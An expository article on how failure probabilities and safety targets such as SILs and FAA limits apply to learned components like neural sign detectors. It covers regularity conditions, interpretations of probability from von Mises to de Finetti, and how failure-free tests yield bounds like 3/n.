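# Why failure probabilities for learned systems depend on regularity conditions

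## Failure probabilities and safety targets for learned components

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data instead of writing it down as rules. A neural network that finds obstacles in a camera image is the standard example. People who build aircraft, trains and chemical plants have long had to state a failure probability for parts whose failure could hurt someone, usually a small one such as at most one failure in a million uses. Some of them now want to do the same for learned components, but such a probability holds only if the inputs, the environment and the component itself behave regularly enough.

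A failure probability usually appears in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as driverless lorries, relies on safety cases. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) describes the underlying rule that every claim needs supporting evidence and reasoning. For a device that warns pilots of forbidden taxiways, the top claim might be that the device is safe enough for use at a certain class of airport. A supporting claim might be that it misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. Test results support that figure only when combined with an argument that the tests resemble conditions at those airports. If that argument fails, the test results are still true, but they no longer support the claim.

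### Per demand and per hour

Engineers measure failures per demand or per hour. A demand is an occasion on which the component must respond correctly. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the component responds wrongly to one demand drawn from a stated input distribution, which specifies how often each kind of input occurs. The failure rate is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour of continuous operation. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) explains that the per-demand measure exists for equipment that acts too rarely for an hourly rate to be suitable. For example, a relief valve on a pressure vessel may go years without being needed. An hourly rate suits a railway interlocking, which works all day to keep two trains from getting conflicting routes.

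IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, grades required reliability in four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The ranges below give each level in both units and follow tables published by two equipment makers, PR electronics and Pepperl+Fuchs. The last column is the inverse of the failure probability and comes from an overview by the standard's publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022).

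| Level | Failure probability per demand (one demand a year or fewer) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent or continuous demand) | Risk falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

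The IEC illustrates the last column with a hazard that would kill one person about every ten years. A safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 lengthens this interval to about 800 years. To do so, it must fail on at most one demand in 80, a probability of 0.0125, which puts it in SIL 1.

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train maker Alstom, uses examples from the Copenhagen Metro, where the interlocking must meet SIL 4 and the door controls SIL 3. The paper translates SIL 4 as one failure in 100,000 years. That fits the strict end of the SIL 4 range in the hourly column, since 10⁻⁹ per hour is one failure in about 114,000 years. The lenient end, 10⁻⁸ per hour, is one in about 11,400 years.

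Converting between failures per demand and failures per hour requires knowing how often demands arise. Suppose a component fails once in a million demands, and every failure is dangerous. With one demand a year, it is ten times better than the strictest limit in the SIL 4 row. With a hundred demands an hour, it produces 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, ten times too many even for SIL 1. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99% accuracy and that this falls short of the SIL rates. Accuracy is measured per input, so the comparison also requires the number of inputs per hour, but the shortfall remains for almost any number. At 99% accuracy, even one safety-relevant input an hour gives 10⁻² failures per hour, a thousand times the loosest limit in the table.

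### Random hardware failures and systematic failures

Hardware can fail because a relay corrodes or radiation upsets a circuit. Nobody can predict which relay will fail next, but a manufacturer can observe a few thousand of them and count the failures. Engineers call these random hardware failures and use the counts to calculate the figures in the table. For equipment that acts rarely, *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) describes the measure as a mean unavailability, the share of time during which the equipment would not work if needed. It depends on how often the parts fail, how they back each other up, how often a crew tests them and how long repairs take. In the simplest case, a valve sticks unnoticed at a rate of once per million hours and a crew tests it once a year. A stuck valve stays stuck for half a year on average before the test reveals it, so the mean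 unavailability is 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.004, which is in the SIL 2 range.

A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a design error, and recurs whenever the cause recurs. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of two threads of a program that wrongly access the same variable. Only a change to the design removes this fault, so replacing the computer does not help. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) points out that software does not wear out and that all its faults are systematic. A method that considers only random failures therefore cannot determine how reliable software is.

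These systematic failures account for a substantial share of control-system failures. The IEC cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, most of them in industrial plants, which traced 44% to the specification, 15% to design and implementation and 6% to installation and commissioning. Roughly two thirds of the failures therefore originated before the system entered service. The sample is small, but the IEC gives systematic failures as its reason for introducing SILs. Besides setting a numerical target, the SIL that a function needs determines which design measures its builders must take against both systematic and hardware faults, according to SOE's *SILs explained*, a guide from a British engineers' society.

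The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first attached probabilities to system failures in 1982, to supplement engineering judgement. Its current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), permits lower probabilities for failures with worse consequences. Failures with minor effects may occur about 10⁻³ times per flight hour, major ones 10⁻⁵, hazardous ones 10⁻⁷, and catastrophic ones, which usually mean the loss of the aircraft, 10⁻⁹. Each figure is an average, defined as the expected number of failures over the whole life of all aircraft of the type, divided by their total flight hours.

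The FAA says exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible because nobody can determine all its possible states, or impractical because it would take too many tests. Developers may then rely on development assurance, the FAA's term for planned steps to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, adds that the software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities. The severity of a failure determines the numerical target for hardware and the level of rigour for software.

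A learned component is software, so it does not wear out and its faults are systematic. But much of development assurance consists of checking a program against written requirements, and the National Academies observe that for a learned component, the data specify what correct functioning is. Since nobody can collect data for every possible input, this specification always has gaps. Pai expects aviation regulators to ask for both a level of development rigour and a numerical target in future.

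### Where the chance comes from

A safety target requires a count of failures, but it is not obvious what to count for a neural network. Once the developers have trained and frozen the network, it computes a fixed function, so the same image always gets the same answer, right or wrong. A failure probability of one in a thousand therefore cannot mean that the network gets a given image wrong one time in a thousand, because it gets that image wrong either every time or never.

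The chance comes in with the inputs. Nobody knows which image the camera will deliver next, and some images are more common than others. Pai defines the failure probability of a learned model accordingly:

failure probability = Σₓ 1(x) · P(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. P(x) is the probability that x occurs, and 1(x) is 1 if the model answers x wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly, so the sum adds up the probabilities of the inputs the model gets wrong. These inputs form the failure region, and the failure probability is the share of all demands that fall into it. For inputs that vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.

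Suppose 90% of the scenes a sign detector processes are clear, 9.9% are rainy, and 0.1% show low sun on wet tarmac. If it gets every scene of the last kind wrong and all the others right, its failure probability is 0.001. If the operator then installs the same network at an airport that faces the evening sun, where low sun on wet tarmac makes up 2% of scenes, the failure probability is 0.02, twenty times as high. A failure probability is therefore defined only for a component together with an input distribution.

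Pai interprets the result as a long-run frequency, the proportion of wrong answers in an endless sequence of random inputs. Two separate questions are whether the inputs met in use have stable frequencies of this kind, and how a finite number of tests can bound a sum that nobody can compute.

Systems that sample their outputs, such as the language models behind chatbots, are an exception. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a correct answer one time and a wrong answer the next. Both the question a user asks and the answer the model samples are random. The formula stays the same, except that the probability of a wrong answer to each input replaces the 0 or 1 for that input. If one question in a hundred is about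 drug doses, and the model answers each of these wrongly with probability 0.05 and all other questions correctly, its failure probability is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005.

Many calculations with these figures also make an assumption about how successive demands are related, usually that the inputs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that each input is drawn separately from one unchanging distribution. An example is drawing marbles from a bag of white marbles and a few red ones, returning each marble and shaking the bag before the next draw. The draws are independent because, after the shaking, the last marble gives no hint about the next. They are identically distributed because the bag's contents stay the same, so the chance of drawing a red marble does too. For a frozen network, the red marbles are the inputs in the failure region. Whether a given input causes a failure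 is fixed, so the only randomness is in which input is drawn.

### From the aircraft to the sign detector

Pai uses an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground, adapted from earlier work by Dmitriev and colleagues, to show how a learned component is given a numerical target. As the aircraft taxis, a neural network searches each image from a forward-facing camera for the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas. A simple rule then determines whether the network has detected a sign in enough images for the system to confirm it and alert the crew. Pai uses "learned component" to mean the network and the rule together.

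The derivation starts with the harm a failure could cause. Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, and the alert is extra protection for when they are distracted, so the safety assessment classes its loss or malfunction as minor. This sets the limit at 10⁻³ per flight hour, the most lenient of the aviation targets (the FAA does not require a numerical analysis for minor failures). For a component whose failure could destroy the aircraft, the derivation would start from 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

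Next the engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the failures that could cause it, and use it to divide the allowance among those failures. Fault trees in aviation normally contain only hardware failures, but Pai also includes the malfunction of the learned component, arguing that his definition gives it a probability too. The share for signs that the component misses is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. This is a tenth of the aircraft-level limit, which comes to 4 × 10⁻³ over the average flight of four hours that the assessment assumes. The assessment also assumes that an aircraft passes two No Entry signs per flight, so Pai halves the share to 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one miss in 5,000. He states this figure per flight, but after the halving it works more like a probability per sign, that is, per demand.

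The network itself may do far worse than that. An aircraft taxiing at up to 30 knots has to detect the sign from no more than 85 metres away and still leave the pilot time to react and brake, and within that window the network examines twelve images. The rule confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so the component fails only when the network misses seven or more. Pai sets the requirement for the network at a miss probability of at most 0.1 per image. If each image is a separate draw with that probability, the chance of seven or more misses in twelve is

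Σ (from i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) · 0.1ⁱ · 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the twelve images the network misses. This is a quarter of the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴. The network could miss 12.4% of the images before the component used up its whole allowance.

A detector that misses one sign image in ten thus becomes a component that misses fewer than one sign in 5,000. The improvement comes entirely from treating the twelve images as i.i.d. draws. Pai uses this assumption to set the requirement but rules it out when checking whether a finished component meets that requirement.

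## What it means for a probability to require regularity conditions

Pai's sum over the twelve images assumes that the network misses each image with some definite probability. In *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (2025), the railway safety engineer Hendrik Schäbe argues that engineers cannot always assume this, because a definite probability exists only if the world behaves regularly. For part of the argument, he cites a paper on computer security that he wrote with Jens Braband of Siemens, *Probability and security – pitfalls and chances* (2016).

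### Two ways to lose a failure probability

Schäbe begins with Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms of probability. The main ones are that every event has a probability of at least 0, that the event that includes every possible outcome has probability 1, and that if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. So if a detector misses a sign with probability 0.001, it finds the sign with probability 0.999. But 0.4 and 0.6 would satisfy the axioms equally well. An engineer cannot use the axioms to determine which number is right, or whether a right number exists at all. Schäbe therefore interprets a probability as the limit that the frequency of an event approaches over many trials.

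We can sometimes work out a probability from symmetry. The six faces of a die are alike, so each is equally likely to land on top, and since the six probabilities add up to 1, each is 1/6. Schäbe thinks that probabilistic laws in general depend on such symmetries and that a strong enough influence can destroy them.

Schäbe's main example is high voltage. Suppose engineers have counted the failures of a signalling device in the laboratory. On a real railway, the device sits near equipment that supplies the trains with power. If it cannot withstand the high voltage and nobody has separated it properly from that equipment, it fails at once, and the laboratory figure is useless. Schäbe calls this problem (A), in which a singular influence, such as high voltage or an attacker, acts on the system and no probability exists any more. In problem (B), a probability still exists but has changed. For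 example, a mechanical part that carries a heavier load in use than it did in the laboratory still fails according to a probability distribution, but not the one the engineers measured.

Engineers take many measures to keep their distributions from changing. Many reliability calculations assume that a part fails at a constant rate, which is false for new parts with manufacturing defects and for worn-out parts. Manufacturers can run new parts before delivery to weed out the defective ones (burn-in), and operators can replace parts before they wear out. Schäbe finds that the standards cover these measures unevenly. For example, IEC 61508 requires burn-in for SIL 3 and SIL 4, while the railway standards and the standard for aircraft electronics do not mention it. He also says that nobody has worked out which of the many measures in the standards prevent problem (A) and which prevent problem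 (B), or proved that the measures suffice.

The high-voltage example does not quite show that a probability can disappear, because a device that is certain to fail under high voltage has a failure probability of 1 there, which is consistent with all the axioms. If surges reach the device at a steady rate, the overall failure rate is easy to calculate. If the laboratory rate is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour and a destructive surge arrives once in 100,000 hours on average, the overall rate is about 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, a thousand times the laboratory rate. This is a drastic case of problem (B). Problem (A) arises only if the surges have no steady rate, for instance because they depend on whether one contractor made a wiring mistake at one site. Whether the engineers then have no probability, or just one that is hard to estimate, depends on what a probability is.

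Schäbe's 2025 paper covers only hardware, so applying his argument to learned components is a further step. In an earlier paper, *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015), he and Braband insist that only physical systems fail, not software. But they took that step themselves in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They treat a learned system as a statistical model that sometimes gives wrong answers, and they count these errors toward the random failures that the SIL allows. As a condition, they require that the training data represent the situations the system will meet and that all copies of the system work in similar environments.

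Pai's definition makes the step easier to follow because it treats the inputs as the source of chance. For a frozen network, problem (B) is that some kinds of input become more or less common, and problem (A) is that the inputs have no stable frequencies. The counterpart of the high-voltage surge might be a technician installing a new camera that swaps red and blue, so that the network misreads nearly every image. The network's failure probability with that camera is close to 1, but the engineers have no rate for how often technicians make this mistake.

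### Sequences with and without a limit

The idea that probabilities exist only under certain conditions goes back to the Austrian-born applied mathematician Richard von Mises, who began publishing on it in 1919. He imagined an experiment that someone repeats for ever under unchanging conditions, and he called the resulting infinite sequence of outcomes a collective. *Agafonov's Proof of Agafonov's Theorem* (2020) gives his two requirements in the form that the logician Alonzo Church reported. For a sequence of successes and failures, they are:

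1. The share of failures among the first n trials approaches a fixed number p as n grows.
2. The share approaches the same p in every infinite subsequence that someone picks out by a rule, provided that the rule decides whether to keep trial n using only the number n and the outcomes of earlier trials.

The number p is then the probability of failure. *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness* (2014) quotes von Mises, who defined probability only "within the given collective". He considered probabilities meaningless without an experiment behind them.

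The requirement about rules excludes sequences in which a gambling system would succeed. Suppose a component fails on exactly every thousandth demand. Its failure frequency has a limit of 0.001, but a rule that keeps only every thousandth demand selects only failures. An operator who knew the pattern could switch the component off in time, and 0.001 would be badly misleading about any particular demand. Clustered failures also violate the requirement, because a rule that keeps only the demands right after a failure selects a larger share of failures.

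A sequence can also lack a limit. Suppose a component succeeds once, fails twice, succeeds four times, fails eight times, and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before.

| Latest run | Demands so far | Failures so far | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 failures | 3 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 4 successes | 7 | 2 | 0.286 |
| 8 failures | 15 | 10 | 0.667 |
| 16 successes | 31 | 10 | 0.323 |
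| 32 failures | 63 | 42 | 0.667 |
| 64 successes | 127 | 42 | 0.331 |
| 128 failures | 255 | 170 | 0.667 |

The share of failures is exactly 2/3 at the end of every run of failures and gets ever closer to 1/3 at the end of the runs of successes. An engineer who stops testing after 127 demands reports a failure probability of about 0.33, and a colleague who continues to 255 reports about 0.67. Further testing doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the frequency never converges. A detector that works in clear weather and fails in fog would produce this record if each spell of weather lasted twice as long as the last. No real climate does that for ever, but the example illustrates problem (A). If a probability is a limiting frequency, there can be no failure probability even though every demand has a definite outcome.

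One objection to collectives is that nobody can observe a limit. Whatever the share of failures is after 255 demands, it could still settle at 0.01 or 0.99. Another complaint is that von Mises's limits are not always well defined. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) defends him by pointing out that he meant his theory as physics, not pure mathematics. Physicists do idealise in this way, as when they treat a planet as a point. But even if a safety engineer accepts this defence, no finite number of tests can prove that the frequency is stable.

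Other objections concern the rules for picking subsequences. In any sequence with infinitely many failures, some list of numbers matches the failed trials exactly, and a rule that selects those trials gives a failure share of 1. Von Mises therefore had to restrict the rules, but he saw no obvious way to do so. The mathematician Abraham Wald showed that collectives exist if the permitted rules can be put in a numbered list. In 1939 Jean Ville found that a collective can still behave in ways that have probability zero, which *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness* (2016) describes as an intrinsic defect. In Ville's example, the share of heads approaches 1/2 but never falls below it, which tosses of a fair coin would almost surely not do. These objections count against collectives as a foundation for mathematics, but they matter less for a failure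 probability, which depends mainly on the frequency being stable.

### Kolmogorov on when the theory applies

Most mathematicians preferred Kolmogorov's axioms, which do not mention collectives. But Kolmogorov also wrote two pages on how the axioms relate to experience, and there he followed von Mises. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), by Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, contains a full translation. Kolmogorov starts with a set of conditions that someone can repeat without limit, such as tossing a coin twice. Under certain further conditions, which he declines to discuss, an event A has a number P(A) with two properties:

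- Principle A: if someone repeats the conditions a large number of times n, and the event happens m times, then it is practically certain that m/n differs only slightly from P(A).
- Principle B: if P(A) is very small, then it is practically certain that the event does not happen on a single repetition.

A railway operator with millions of journeys a year relies on Principle A, and a passenger who boards one train relies on Principle B. Neither principle helps to decide which events have a probability. In a 1951 encyclopedia article that Shafer and Vovk quote, Kolmogorov denied that every uncertain event has a definite probability. He called its existence a hypothesis that someone has to verify or justify "in each individual case". Later, according to *Randomness*, he distinguished everyday randomness, the absence of any regularity, from stochastic randomness, which probability theory studies.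 The doubling runs show how a failure record can lack stochastic randomness and so fall outside probability theory.

Kolmogorov's condition is weaker than i.i.d. inputs. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, considers whether Principle A follows from Principle B, as many of Kolmogorov's predecessors thought. It does for i.i.d. trials, where the probability that the frequency m/n differs from P(A) by more than ε is at most 1/(4nε²). With a million trials and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.0025, which is small enough to disregard under Principle B. But the calculation treats the million trials as one large experiment and assumes that they are independent, and Kolmogorov had not yet introduced independence when he stated his principles. A frequency can be stable without independence, as with the component that fails on every thousandth demand. An engineer who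 only wants to state a long-run failure frequency therefore needs less than i.i.d. inputs. Pai needs i.i.d. inputs for his sum because he also calculates how often seven misses coincide.

The phrase "practically certain" is a weak point, as *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) explains. Nobody can promise that a fair coin tossed a million times will land heads about half the time, only that a large deviation is highly improbable. If "improbable" means "infrequent", then explaining probability by frequency is circular. Avoiding the circularity requires a separate rule, something like Principle B, so even the frequency view involves a human decision to disregard very improbable events.

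### Probability as a degree of belief

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti went further and held that probabilities do not exist in the world at all. In his view, a probability is a person's degree of belief, which we can measure by the bets that person considers fair. If an engineer thinks 20 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 euro if a component fails tomorrow, her probability that it will fail is 0.2.

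The axioms then follow from requiring her prices to be consistent. Suppose she would pay 60 cents for the ticket on failure and also 60 cents for a ticket on success. Someone could sell her both for 1.20 euros, and she would get back exactly 1 euro whatever happened. To rule out such certain losses, her probabilities of failure and success, as given by her prices, must add up to 1. Similar arguments establish the other basic rules. None of these arguments requires the event to be repeatable.

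Problem (A) therefore never arises for de Finetti. An engineer can hold a degree of belief, perhaps 0.3, that the contractor made a wiring mistake, even though the contractor wired the site only once. The doubling runs cause no trouble either. A person who has worked out the pattern gives each future failure a probability of 0 or 1, and a person who has not may give it 0.5. De Finetti's followers can add that an operator who refuses to name a number must still decide whether to run the train, and by running it he acts as though the risk were small enough. They can also point out that a frequentist who says tomorrow's trials resemble yesterday's is expressing a belief too.

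De Finetti still had to explain why people with such beliefs should care about frequencies. He did so with the concept of exchangeability. A person regards a sequence of demands as exchangeable if the order makes no difference to her probabilities, so that "failure, success, success" is exactly as likely for her as "success, success, failure". De Finetti proved that if she regards an endless sequence as exchangeable, her probability for any particular series of n results with k failures must have the form

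P = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ), with θ running from 0 to 1.

The expression θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability of that series if the demands are i.i.d. and each fails with probability θ. The integral averages this probability over the possible values of θ, weighted by the probability distribution μ. Her beliefs are therefore the same as if she thought the demands were i.i.d. with an unknown failure probability θ.

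Suppose she thinks the supplier has delivered either a good network that fails on 0.1% of demands or a bad one that fails on 10%, and she considers them equally likely. Her probability that the first demand fails is the average, 0.0505. "Failure, success" and "success, failure" both have probability 0.0455, so the order makes no difference. Yet the demands are not independent for her, because if the first one fails, she becomes nearly sure that she has the bad network, and her probability that the second fails rises to 0.099. If she regarded the demands as independent with a known failure probability, test results would not change her probability that the next demand fails.

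By the theorem, her judgement of exchangeability commits her to believing with probability 1 that the share of failures will approach a limit, so she must give the doubling runs probability zero. Von Mises's condition on the world, that such a limit exists, thus becomes a condition on her beliefs. To use test results directly as evidence about failures in use, she must also regard the tests and the later demands as members of one exchangeable sequence. If she tested the sign detector in summer drizzle and it will work at an airport that faces the evening sun, she knows of a difference that matters and cannot honestly treat the two kinds of demand as interchangeable. She still has a degree of belief about failures at the new airport, but the test results no longer determine it, however many there are.

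De Finetti also studied a weaker judgement, partial exchangeability. The engineer might treat low-sun scenes as interchangeable with each other, and rainy scenes as interchangeable with each other, but not low-sun scenes with rainy ones. She then needs tests of each kind and a separate belief about how often each kind occurs. This judgement is often more reasonable for a learned component, but it requires more evidence.

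Consistency alone is a weak requirement for a safety figure. One engineer can believe the failure probability is 10⁻³ and another 10⁻⁹ without either being exposed to a certain loss. If both regard the demands as exchangeable and neither has ruled out the true frequency from the start, enough shared data will bring their estimates together. Without such data, they may continue to disagree. Braband (2017) observes in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* that a safety authority must ultimately accept the risk assessment and that subjective probabilities are hard to handle in the approval process. This is a good reason for an authority to ask for more than a sincere belief, though it does not refute de Finetti.

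### Which demands to count together

Even someone who accepts frequencies has to decide which demands to count. If the sign detector again fails only on scenes with low sun on wet tarmac, its failure frequency among all scenes is 0.001. If sunset scenes are 5% of the total and include all the difficult ones, the frequency among them is 0.02. Among scenes with low sun on wet tarmac, it is 1. An image received at sunset may belong to all three groups, so it has three different failure frequencies. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Choosing the narrowest group does not solve it, because a frozen network's failure frequency on a single image is either 0 or 1.

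Engineers often take the failure probability of a relief valve or similar safety barrier from a database. *Les Probabilités Défaillance comme Indicateurs de Performance des Barrières Techniques de Sécurité* (2009) points out that engineers who do this assume their barrier is physically similar to those in the database and operates under the same conditions. In practice, many factors affect each barrier's reliability, and the population of barriers is often very mixed. The paper concludes that the frequency definition of probability is then no longer appropriate.

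Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that frequentists share this problem with anyone whose account of probability gives real guidance on what to believe, including some subjectivists. An account that permits any consistent belief avoids the problem, but Hájek objects that it leaves unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions. He proposes treating all probabilities as conditional. The detector's failure probability is 0.02 given a sunset scene and 0.001 given any scene, and these two statements do not conflict. This removes the question of which is the real probability, but Hájek concedes that people still have to choose which one to act on.

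A safety case can often avoid choosing a reference class for a single image, because its claim covers a large number of demands. If the claim is about all scenes at a stated airport over a year, the reference class is part of the claim. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue more generally in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that making many predictions at once mitigates the problem. For example, if two methods give different failure probabilities for the same 10,000 demands, counting the failures will usually show that at least one method is wrong, whereas no outcome of a single demand could show this. However, this check works only for groups that recur often enough for their failures to be counted, and some of the scenes that matter most for safety are rare.

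### Sets of probabilities

A middle position keeps probabilities but does not require a single number. When more than one distribution is consistent with the evidence, the engineer specifies all such distributions and reports the lowest and highest failure probabilities they give. The statistician Peter Walley developed a theory of this kind, called imprecise probabilities, in 1991.

If she knows only that low sun on wet tarmac makes up between 0.1% and 2% of scenes, the failure probability of the sign detector lies between 0.001 and 0.02. This range is enough to show that the detector meets a requirement of 0.05, but not whether it meets one of 0.01. To find out, she should collect data on how often such scenes occur, since further tests of the network on those scenes would not narrow the range. Bounds can also be used for the doubling runs, where the failure frequency has no limit but stays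 between about 1/3 and 2/3 in the long run. The component therefore fails on less than 70% of demands in the long run, even though no single failure probability exists.

If the engineer assumes nothing about the inputs, the failure probability of any network that gets at least one input wrong and at least one right could be anywhere from 0 to 1. This is because she has to allow for a distribution that contains only inputs the network gets wrong, and for another that contains only inputs it gets right. A network with 99.9999% accuracy in tests therefore has the same range as a bad one. Any narrower range depends on a regularity assumption about the inputs, which she has to defend separately from the test results.

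A range of probabilities does not always settle a decision. An operator who learns that the failure probability lies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³ still has to choose how cautious to be. Someone also has to justify the ends of the range, which can be as hard as justifying a single number. But a range shows that evidence is missing, whereas readers might mistake a single number within it for a measurement.

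### Two other meanings of regularity

In estimation theory, "regularity conditions" means something different, mostly smoothness conditions on a family of distributions that ensure the usual formulas for error margins work. Suppose a component's response times are spread evenly between 0 and an unknown maximum T, and an engineer estimates T by the longest of 99 observed times. On average the estimate is too low by T/100, or 1%. In a family that meets the conditions, errors typically shrink with the square root of the number of observations, which would suggest an error nearer 10%. The usual formulas fail here because the range of possible observations depends on T itself. The response times still have a definite distribution, so their probabilities exist even though the conditions fail.

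Philosophers use "regularity" for the rule that a person's degree of belief should be zero only for what is impossible. Learning from evidence multiplies earlier probabilities, so a probability of zero stays zero. An engineer who gave probability zero to a hidden failure region would have to keep it at zero even after watching the component fail there. The rule is hard to keep when there are infinitely many possibilities, and Kolmogorov did not adopt it. He wrote that an event with probability zero might still occur in a long enough series of trials. Vovk shows that this remark is consistent with Kolmogorov's first five axioms but not with the sixth, which concerns infinite sequences of events. The rule restricts what a person may believe and imposes no condition on the environment of a learned component.

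### Which reading is defensible

The claim that probability ceases to exist without regularity is literally true only if we define probability as a limiting frequency. De Finetti's engineer can always assign a probability, and the high-voltage example does not refute her. But the claim can also mean that tests support a failure probability for a system in use only if the demands in the tests and in use share a stable frequency, or if people have good reason to treat them as exchangeable. Frequentists and followers of de Finetti can both accept this evidential claim, and a safety case needs nothing more, because a safety authority wants to know what the tests establish rather than what the manufacturer believes.

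Schäbe's distinction is still useful on this reading, but the two problems now differ in whether engineers can put limits on the new frequencies. In problem (B), engineers know enough about the change to measure these frequencies or at least limit them, so they can replace the old figure with a new one or a range. In problem (A), they have no grounds for any limit on how often the harmful influence will occur, so the range extends up to the failure probability under that influence, which is 1 for the device that cannot withstand high voltage. Someone may still offer a figure of one in a million, and de Finetti would call it a probability, but the laboratory tests would not be evidence for it.

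## How failure-free tests become a failure bound

Suppose engineers test a sign detector on inputs like those it will meet in use, and it makes no mistakes. It could still fail on inputs they didn't try, but they can calculate how high its failure probability could be before a test without mistakes would be surprising. Engineers have long done this calculation for conventional equipment and software. *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* (Braband and Schäbe, 2022) does it for neural networks.

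### From n clean tests to 3/n

Let p be the failure probability per demand and n the number of test demands, all of which the component handled correctly.

1. One demand succeeds with probability 1 − p. Using the same p for every test assumes that the developers have frozen the component and that the test inputs all come from one distribution.
2. All n demands succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the demands are independent.
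3. The testers recorded no failures, so they treat all n demands as successes. This assumes that they would have noticed every failure.
4. They look for the p at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%, which means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
5. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.
6. They claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability in use is below 3/n. This assumes that the test inputs are representative of those in use.

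With 3,000 failure-free tests, the bound is 0.001. If the true failure probability were 0.002, the chance of seeing no failures would be only 0.25%. If it were 0.0001, the chance would be 74%, so the record is consistent with a component that good, though it fits one that never fails even better. Pai's sign detector is allowed to miss at most one sign in 5,000, so demonstrating this by testing takes 15,000 signs without a miss. Supporting a claim of one failure in a million takes three million tests without a failure.

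For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n instead of 3/n, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6. If the testers record one failure instead of none, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

The requirement that the component be frozen matters most when a test fails, because the developers may want to repair the component and still count the clean tests from before the repair. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, object that a repair can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. They see no way to become confident in the repair except to run the program for a long time without a failure. Their objection is stronger for a neural network, since retraining it on a few difficult images can change its answers to many others. If a network fails on test 2,999 and the developers retrain it,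 the count of failure-free tests therefore restarts from zero.

### What 95% confidence means

The 5% in step 4 is an upper limit on the chance that an inadequate component, one with a true failure probability of 3/n or more, gets through n tests without a failure. It does not give the probability that a component that has passed is good.

Engineers often confuse the confidence level with the probability that the software meets the requirement. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets the requirement, which doesn't follow from the derivation. Suppose the requirement is a failure probability below 0.001, and 1,000 networks each go through 3,000 tests. Ten of them never fail, and the other 990 have a failure probability of exactly 0.001, just missing the requirement.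 About 49 of those 990 pass every test by luck, as do all ten that never fail. Only 10 of the 59 networks that pass, or 17%, meet the requirement, although the test had 95% confidence.

Repeated attempts also weaken the claim. Suppose a manufacturer produces 20 successive versions of a network, each with a failure probability of 0.001, and gives each version 3,000 fresh tests. The chance that at least one version passes every test is 64%. If the safety case mentions only that version, a reader will think that a bad product had only a 5% chance of passing. The manufacturer should therefore disclose the failed attempts.

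### The chance of another clean run

To get the probability that a component is good, an engineer has to specify what she believed before the tests. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This is de Finetti's formula for exchangeable demands with equal weight on every value. Her probability for n clean demands is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all values of p:

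∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

In the same way, her probability for 2n clean demands is 1/(2n + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that n more demands succeed after n have succeeded:

(n + 1)/(2n + 1)

For 3,000 demands this is 3,001/6,001, so a network that has just passed 3,000 tests has only a slightly better than even chance of passing another 3,000. Its chance of handling the next million demands without a failure is 3,001/1,003,001, or 0.3%.

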